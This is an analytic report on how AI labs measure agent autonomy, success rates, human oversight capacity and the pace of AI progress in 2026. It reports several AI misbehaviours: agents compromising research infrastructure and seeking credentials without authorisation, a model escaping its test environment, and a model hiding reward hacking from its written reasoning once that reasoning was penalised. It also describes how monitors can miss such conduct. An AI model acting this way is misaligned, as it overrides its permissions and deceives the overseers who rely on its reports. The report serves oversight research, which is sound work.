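Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. They come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees only individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, and can't reliably link them into sessions. Privacy constraints prevent staff from reading the data, so Claude classified it.

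Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects it fell partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

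A measure based on one turn in a thousand reflects the most ambitious uses and provides very little information about ordinary ones. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that divides a job among subagents takes less time while doing just as much without help.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also become more common with experience, rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic explains that beginners check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

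That is plausible, but the comparison is partly between different people. The approval data include only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more trusting from the start, or may have kept using the tool because it suited their work. Each interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but nobody counted the mistakes that users missed. Anthropic advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, since this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data show that experienced users work differently, but not that they catch as many faults. Anthropic also sells a product that is more attractive with fewer interruptions.

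On Anthropic's API, people supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. There was some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified 0.8% of all actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million tool calls. One example is sending an email to a customer.

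Some limits on autonomy come from the model. Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude stops at the right moments, and some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary.

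### Could the models do more than they are allowed to?

Anthropic thinks AI models can handle more autonomy than they are given in use, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that Claude's longest turns lengthened smoothly. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked, they should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic also found that in its own staff's sessions between August and December, success on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

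The smooth trend is weaker evidence of gradual improvement than it seems. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average over all users, who don't all start giving the agent harder work on the day a model comes out, so sudden improvements could easily look gradual in the chart. The figures from Anthropic's staff show people handing over more and getting better results, but Anthropic released better models during those months, so capability may have grown as fast as autonomy did.

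Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, compared with about 42 minutes for the longest turns, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The five hours refer to how long the tasks would take a person, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent itself worked. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would account for the whole difference.

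AI systems can probably handle more autonomy than they are given, if only because people make so many small requests. A later study by Anthropic, covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, and much of that must be routine. But this gap alone doesn't justify giving AI systems more autonomy. In most jobs, an agent that fails half of its five-hour tasks should get less than five hours of unsupervised work.

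### Success on OpenAI's own research

Anthropic's study has a lot to say about how long agents work and much less about whether the work was any good. OpenAI has published more on this, in two accounts of how its researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, came out in September. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed in November with estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without help:

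| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to sort tasks by how long they would take a person and to judge how each one ended. OpenAI counted only tasks with a "ground truth" outcome, meaning evidence of what happened, such as a log showing that a requested training run had started. It excluded uncertain outcomes and omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from the trend chart. The November report updated the method, so percentages from the two reports shouldn't be mixed.

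Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the success rate a good deal. Suppose 46 tasks clearly succeeded, 54 clearly failed, and the classifier labeled another 30 uncertain. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 58%. Tasks with unclear outcomes probably differ from the rest. It is obvious whether a crashed program has been fixed, while a literature review can look finished and still be useless.

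Success without help is a strict measure in one respect, because a single hint from a researcher can disqualify a task. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that fails to finish a task alone may therefore still save its user most of a day. This helps reconcile the table with OpenAI's announcement, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks *under human direction*, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The unaided success rate, which was at most 35% for a day's work, is the relevant figure for a company that wants to stop supervising its agent.

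According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Their use of agents also grew quickly, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Agents ran for an average of nearly 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent the whole workday watching them could give each hour of agent work about ten minutes of attention. The computing and hours figures measure activity, so an agent that tries the same thing five times before giving up adds to them as much as one that succeeds.

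So far, people have made most of the decisions about what to do. In the September data, high-level planning made up very little of the text OpenAI's agents produced. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described ideas they had worked out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This is a move towards shared decisions, but success rates would barely reflect it.

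OpenAI has also reduced its agents' autonomy while their capability was growing, so a cut in permissions does not necessarily mean that capability has fallen. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service, then restored it with extra restrictions. On 7 August, it confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

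### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI found that agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference, when a finished model answers requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers hand over.

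Suppose, with invented numbers except for the 79% and 25%, that researchers delegate only two kinds of task:

| | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 10% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Writing inference code | 90% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Overall | | 24% | | 47% |

Overall success almost doubles between March and October, rising by 23 points. If researchers had delegated the same mix of work in October as in March, it would have risen only to 30%. By that measure, better agents account for about 6 of the 23 points, and the change in what researchers delegated accounts for the rest. If we use October's mix for both months instead, better agents account for about 11 points. The two estimates differ because the agents improved most at the work that researchers started to delegate more, and neither estimate is more correct.

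OpenAI acknowledges that a change in the tasks given to agents may explain part of the improvement in their success rate, but doesn't say how much. Its September report shows notable growth between January and August in the use of agents to monitor runs, the work with the highest success rate in the November breakdown. Researchers also learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them, which raises the rate within every category. But OpenAI found that researchers delegated more long and high-level tasks over time, which should lower the rate. Agents' scores on fixed benchmarks rose during those months, so some of the improvement is real. To measure how much, OpenAI could give October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

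In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran without a person. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 30% of their tasks and agents finished 46% of those alone, agents would be finishing about 14% of all tasks alone. We therefore can't tell from these two figures which company relies more on its agents.

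### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses this kind of data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's with its Gemini Argon model. Naam puts the time horizon for an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and errors in the agents' tools. By Naam's count, horizons extrapolated from the ECI are much longer, at about 6 hours (41 times Google's figure) and 9 hours (33 times OpenAI's).

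The 6-hour and 9-hour figures are predictions from ECI scores. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR measured little more than half the figure predicted this way, although it tested an earlier version of the model. If the predictions for OpenAI's models are too high by the same proportion, the gap for those models shrinks from 33-fold to about 19-fold.

The two kinds of horizon probably also measure task length by different people's working time. METR times people who are new to the project, and experts may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would need, a task that METR would label as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. The 19-fold gap would then shrink to about twofold. But ten is the top of the range, and if OpenAI's researchers are only three times as fast, a sixfold gap remains.

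Tasks that no agent could complete can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If one task in ten were impossible at every length, it would have to succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, and it could do that only on tasks of up to about 11 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall proportionally less, to 93 minutes. If one task in five were impossible, the agent would never reach 80%, however short the tasks. METR designs its tasks to be clear and solvable, whereas a researcher may ask for something that turns out to make no sense. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this difference, and Naam finds that the uncertainty in it doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

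Differences in grading could push the comparison either way. METR's grading programs accept work that a careful colleague might send back, which lengthens benchmark horizons. OpenAI counts only unaided successes, so a task the agent would probably have completed can count as a failure if a researcher steps in too early. But the classifier may count flawed work as a success. TechRadar reports that work agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

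Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. Here the choice of success rate matters a lot. The four percentages in OpenAI's table allow a rough check with METR's formula, if the geometric middle of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) stands for the whole range. In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7 hours. The curve therefore lost 0.46 with one doubling of task length, compared with 0.69 in March. Extending both curves to shorter tasks gives these horizons:

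| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve became flatter because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. As a result, the 50% horizon grew quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two data points per month are too few for a precise estimate, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. October's 80% figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since Naam's includes an adjustment and October's doesn't. Still, the same records support both "fast progress" and "slow progress", depending on how reliable the agent has to be.

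We think Naam is right about how people use these charts. Anyone who reads a benchmark horizon of several hours and leaves an agent alone with several hours of real work will see it fail much more often than they expect. The data give less support to the claim that the charts are wrong about capability, because differences in context, task selection and extrapolation could explain most of the gap. For the company's code reviewer, even 16 minutes is too long a limit for unsupervised work. A review takes an engineer about 10 minutes, and a success rate just above 80% would mean dozens of bad decisions among a few hundred merges a week.

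### Work judged by the people who normally do it

OpenAI's figures cover delegated tasks with checkable outcomes. Open-ended research often has no such outcome, so someone who knows the subject has to judge it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a way to do this, called a shadow evaluation. A team based mainly at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team gave leading AI agents these questions, six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit for model use. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or looked them up.

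The authors rejected both. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews raised the right objections, they mostly added caveats to the existing findings. They also finished with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it.

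Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. But some problems in the logs don't depend on the reviewers' taste. For example, the agents ignored explicit limits on paper length and instructions about how long to spend exploring.

A company could run a broader trial on tasks from its own staff. The people who normally do the tasks would grade each model's output against the standard the company expects of an employee. The trial could cover routine work as well as research, and would use the company's own files and conventions, which public benchmarks leave out.

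Suppose two models have the same ECI score, but one averages 65% of the employee standard and the other 82% (these numbers are invented). If the company had chosen between them by ECI, it would not have known about the 17-point difference. The averages could also be misleading, because they give partial credit. An employee may still need to find and fix the problems in a report that scores 82%, which can take longer than expected if nobody knows where they are.

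People should do the grading, because AI models can favour their own output when they grade work. This is a problem for any record of success that relies on AI grading, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's partly do. The problem is smaller where there is evidence of what actually happened, such as the outcomes OpenAI requires. Elsewhere, people need to grade a sample. The company could have an engineer review 50 of the agent's merges without seeing the agent's verdict, then compare the faults the engineer finds with those the agent reported.

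## How is the capacity to oversee AI measured?

Reviewing 50 of the agent's merges at ten minutes each takes an engineer more than a working day. If the agent merges twice as many changes, the same amount of reviewing covers half as large a share of them. A company that relies on such checks needs to know how much of the agent's work needs checking and how much checking is done.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and development (R&D) and its effects. Ten of them relate to oversight. They are meant for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents increasingly help build the next models, but most would suit any company whose agents write code.

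### Demand, capacity and achievement

In Chan and colleagues' definition, people oversee a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing output for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight achieved is how much it gets. The difference is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

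The formula doesn't include oversight capacity. A company with plenty of expertise, staff time and monitoring tools can still achieve little oversight because it wants to save money or its best reviewers are busy with a product launch.

People disagree about how much oversight is enough, since checking costs money and slows research. Chan and colleagues avoid this question by tracking changes in the demand for oversight instead of its absolute level. Their metrics could therefore show that an oversight gap is growing, but not whether it was acceptable to begin with.

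Automation can narrow the gap between the oversight AI needs and the oversight people can provide. If agents take over routine coding, researchers have more time to check results. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. AI tools may make review easier, and agents may eventually make fewer mistakes than people do, which would reduce the need for oversight. Chan and colleagues compare this with high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly language (low-level processor instructions) and still have it behave roughly as they intend. Compilers, which translate high-level code for the processor, rarely have bugs, so the comparison is encouraging only if agents become about as dependable.

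Automation can also widen the gap. Researchers may spend the time they save on building stronger models. Agents produce more code and experiments for people to check, and some results may be harder to understand, perhaps because they use unfamiliar mathematics. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer reviewers, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of the code they used to get from writing it. If AI speeds up progress, each decision matters more, because the next model could be a much bigger step than the last.

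### When output doubles and staff numbers don't

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 400 outputs a day, such as code changes or analyses, and a careful review takes 10 minutes. Ten people who each spend four hours a day reviewing can check 240 outputs, or 60% of the total. If output doubles twice, to 1,600 a day, the same ten people can check 15%.

| Outputs a day | Hours needed to review everything | Share reviewed at 10 minutes each | Minutes available per output |
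|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67 | 60% | 6 |
| 800 | 133 | 30% | 3 |
| 1,600 | 267 | 15% | 1.5 |

If the company thinks every output needs a careful review, the gap grows from 160 outputs a day to 1,360. Closing it by hiring would take 67 reviewers in all.

The company could instead require a person to approve every output, and could then report 100% coverage. At 1,600 outputs a day, each output would get 90 seconds of review. Reports of coverage should therefore include a measure of depth, such as minutes per review.

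The fourfold rise in output increases the number of missed faults more than fourfold. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a serious fault, reviewers pick outputs at random, and a careful review catches 80% of the faults it covers. With 400 outputs a day, reviewers catch about two of the four faults and miss two. With 1,600 outputs, they still catch about two but miss 14. To reduce the number missed to two again, the agents' fault rate would have to fall almost sevenfold, from 1% to about 0.15%, because there are four times as many outputs and people check a smaller share of them.

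The company can catch more faults by choosing which outputs to review. If half of all faults are in the riskiest 15% of outputs, reviewing only those catches 40% of all faults, compared with 12% for a random 15%. Tools that cut a review from 10 minutes to 2.5 would restore the original 60% coverage, if the shorter review catches as many faults. The company can test both assumptions by having engineers carefully review a random sample of the outputs that others skipped or hurried through.

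### Five records a company could keep

Chan and colleagues recommend five of their metrics to companies that want to track how automation affects oversight. They also rate how feasible each one is and how sensitive its results would be, meaning how much publishing them could inform competitors or damage the company's reputation.

| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
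| Permission lists | Actions AI systems may take, and the approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Time allocation | How researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to each major decision, and what oversight it had | Low to moderate | High |
| Defects by level of review | Share of AI outputs with defects, and how long people took to find them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
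| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI systems to undermine the work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

A permission list is the easiest to compile, because a company that runs agents has already had to decide what they may do. An entry might allow the agent to merge changes to documentation without review but require an engineer's approval for changes to the login system. If the company starts to allow more consequential actions without review, oversight demand has probably risen. But the list records only policy. In practice, managers may grant exceptions freely, or engineers may approve changes without reading them. The list also leaves out reliability, and a long list of permissions may be reasonable for an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

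To measure time allocation, software would classify the activity on researchers' screens. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI output would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent on review measure part of the oversight achieved. But if researchers double their review time while output quadruples, each output gets half as much attention. Fewer hours could mean that people have better tools or have stopped reading closely. The software would also miss mental effort and any thinking done away from the computer.

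An AI company could add a short survey to the sign-off for each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. The survey would ask whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. Greater AI involvement suggests a greater need for oversight, because a mistake would do more harm. The answers are subjective, and researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey can also miss AI's influence on earlier steps. For example, an executive may choose a code-reviewing agent from a shortlist that an AI system compiled, without knowing which candidates it left out.

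Defect records come closest to measuring the gap. For each output, the company records whether a person reviewed it and what defects people found, including how serious each defect was and when it was found. Chan and colleagues think defect records take the most effort of the five measures, partly because people and agents often write different parts of the same file.

Defect records can also mislead if the company checks some outputs more thoroughly than others. Suppose 5% of changes contain a defect, whether or not they are reviewed. Reviewers find 80% of the defects in the changes they check, so the records show a defect rate of 4%. Only 20% of the defects in unreviewed changes are ever found, so the recorded rate for those is 1%. Unreviewed changes then look four times as safe, even though more of their defects reach customers. The company could correct this by applying the same thorough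 audit to a random sample from each group. It should also compare changes of the same age, since older changes have had more time to fail.

Subversion incidents include sabotaging experiments, manipulating evaluation results and hiding misbehaviour. Failed attempts also count, because they indicate that the agents need more oversight. The record of each incident should describe how people detected it and whether the system seemed to pursue a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rise in recorded incidents may mean worse behaviour or better detection, and the count will be too low if agents conceal what they do.

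The total also depends on what the company considers an incident. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents in September 2026. In one, a model fabricated a citation, and in another, a model sought credentials without authorisation. The fabrication could be an ordinary error, but a total of six counts it the same as the attempt to get credentials. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google didn't class its incidents as misalignment or think they warranted disclosure. Two companies with identical events could therefore publish very different totals.

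### What companies publish

OpenAI's disclosure covers part of the metric on subversion incidents, and Anthropic has published more about scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The three measures do not cover researchers' time, defects by level of review, or permission lists.

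Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports oversight figures for Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working on it at any one time. An automated monitor checked all of the agents' actions before they took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system examined activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

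According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so this channel sends people roughly one in every one or two million. These figures don't count the work staff see from agents they run themselves. Still, "100% monitored" refers to monitoring by software and is very weak evidence of how much people review.

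The number of blocked decisions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. If all 21,000 blocks were correct, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful decisions would have missed about 1,100, while one that catches half would have missed 21,000. Another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, oversight red-teaming, would help distinguish these cases. In a controlled experiment, the company instructs an AI system to subvert the work and records how often its oversight systems detect the attempt. This measures oversight capacity directly, but staged attempts may differ from real ones, and the experiment can't show how often agents would try without instructions.

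Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week in July. This share is a poor measure of oversight because safety work includes research as well as supervision, and some of it depends more on people than on computing power.

Companies collect nearly all of these figures themselves, so outsiders have trouble checking them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far this can go at present. METR saw internal evidence and could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Usefully, METR was allowed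 to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. But it says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

Staff surveys are easier to publish but can be weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the cited results of a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey and the lack of detail in the questions, and added that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

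### A person in the loop

Companies often mention human involvement to reassure people about automation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, finds that AI is automating some components of AI R&D "but humans remain involved". This finding describes how much of the work is automated but doesn't establish how many errors those people would catch.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, explains why human oversight may add little. It cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms while an AI system suggested how to classify each one. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and automation bias affected radiologists at every level of experience. All were qualified to disagree with the system, so the experiment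 is good evidence that qualified reviewers don't always judge independently. It doesn't measure how large the effect would be in code review, where engineers can run tests to check a suggestion.

People can also come to approve an AI system's recommendations out of habit. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls arrangements like this "quasi-automation", and advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

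People should follow good recommendations, so accepting them often isn't a fault in itself. This makes approval rates, including those in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, very hard to interpret. If four of an agent's 400 changes are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault approves the other 396, or 99%, while a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it approves 100%.

A more informative measure is the share of known faults that reviewers catch. Over a month, the company could add 20 changes with deliberate faults to the review queue, removing any approved ones before they reach customers. If reviewers catch 16, they are probably reading the changes, but if they catch only three, approval has become a formality. Twenty faults are too few to distinguish an 80% catch rate from 70%, but enough to distinguish it from 15%.

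Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they notice. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even reviewers with formal authority may hesitate to overrule a system if they expect to get in trouble when the system was right.

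Expertise may decline more slowly, and counting reviewers or their hours would not reveal the decline. An engineer who has not written code for two years may review a change carefully for ten minutes and still miss a fault because they no longer know which other parts of the product depend on the changed code. Repeating the test with new faults of similar difficulty could reveal the decline. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 faults last year and catch 9 of 20 this year, with the same time per change, the company has lost oversight capacity.

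### Why readable reasoning is a fragile indicator

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can search this text for signs that a model is cheating or misunderstands its task. This could make oversight much easier, since reading an agent's plan may be quicker than reconstructing it from the finished code. But the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* warned in April 2025.

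The problem became measurable when Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who tracked only the text would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often the model used terms related to reward hacking. Over the same period, features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

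A rough calculation combines these figures. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies to their number:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadruple, while mentioned ones fall by only about 10%. This is much less than the 61% drop in terminology, which suggests that the model also used less of that terminology when it mentioned a shortcut. The calculation treats features associated with hacking as a count of hacks, so the numbers are only illustrative.

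In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the same percentages may not apply to a large one. But it shows how an indicator can seem to improve while the behaviour it is supposed to reveal gets worse. Google could detect this because it had evidence from the model's solutions as well as its reasoning.

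Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's call for the rest of the industry to preserve reasoning transparency too. Thezvi thinks this restraint has largely worked so far, but that written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure from training. Models also do more of their thinking without writing it down.

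Researchers can test how well a model controls the content of its written reasoning. A model with more control could more easily leave out what a reader is looking for. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that tests for it did not exist yet.

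## Has progress sped up, and what happens when a safety threshold depends on the answer?

Faster progress leaves less time to build a missing benchmark before the next model arrives. Under its safety policy, Anthropic also treats the pace of progress itself as a warning sign. One threshold is reached when AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. In 2026, Anthropic's safeguards therefore came to depend partly on whether the charted rate of progress had doubled.

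### One line or two

Evaluators can describe steady progress with a straight line, and a change of pace with a line that bends:

steady: y = a + b × t

with a break: y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

y is a model's score on a scale such as the ECI, t is its release date, and b is the pace of progress. The last term is zero until date k, when the pace changes from b to b + c.

The line with a break always fits past scores at least as well as the straight one, because it becomes straight when c is zero. A better fit alone therefore does not establish a break. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) accounts for this by penalising each extra parameter. With 20 scores, a break must cut the sum of squared errors by about 26% to justify adding c and k. Another solution is to fit both lines to early scores and compare how well they predict later ones.

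How soon a change in pace becomes visible depends on its size, the scatter in the scores and the number of models released since. Suppose a new model comes out every two months, scores typically land 3 points from the trend, and analysts know that the earlier pace was 10 points a year. This table shows the ratio of the change in pace to its standard error, the typical error in estimating it. Analysts usually want a ratio of at least 2.

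| Time since the break | New models | Pace doubles to 20 | Pace rises to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 months | 4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

The doubling in pace takes about six months to stand out, and by then the trend is 5 points above the old one. A 1.4-fold speed-up takes a year to detect. Speed-ups are harder to detect in real data, because the earlier pace is uncertain too. Analysts also tend to choose the date of the break after seeing the scores, which makes it easy to mistake a run of good results for a change of pace.

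The ECI suits this kind of test because its method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build a trend into the scores. Ho and colleagues found that the method could detect rapid accelerations, such as those that automated AI research might cause. They estimated that leading models had improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Double that pace, 1.1 units a year, would be far outside the interval, but a pace only 20% faster would still be inside it.

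### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a break, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured its errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated these steps. The main test was how well each curve predicted the next six months of data.

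Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two trend lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

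A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The acceleration might therefore be limited to what developers train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

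That acceleration began in 2024, when AI was not yet doing much of the research. A second acceleration would be stronger evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found no clear sign of one in METR's time horizons in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the confidence interval, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

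### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes two ways to reach its threshold for automated research and development (R&D). One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress. The policy defines a doubling as achieving in one year the progress that would take two years at the baseline pace.

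Anthropic compares its current pace with a two-part baseline: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on average, gained 12 a year during their best long stretch, and now gain 19. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast as the average but only about 1.6 times as fast as the best stretch.

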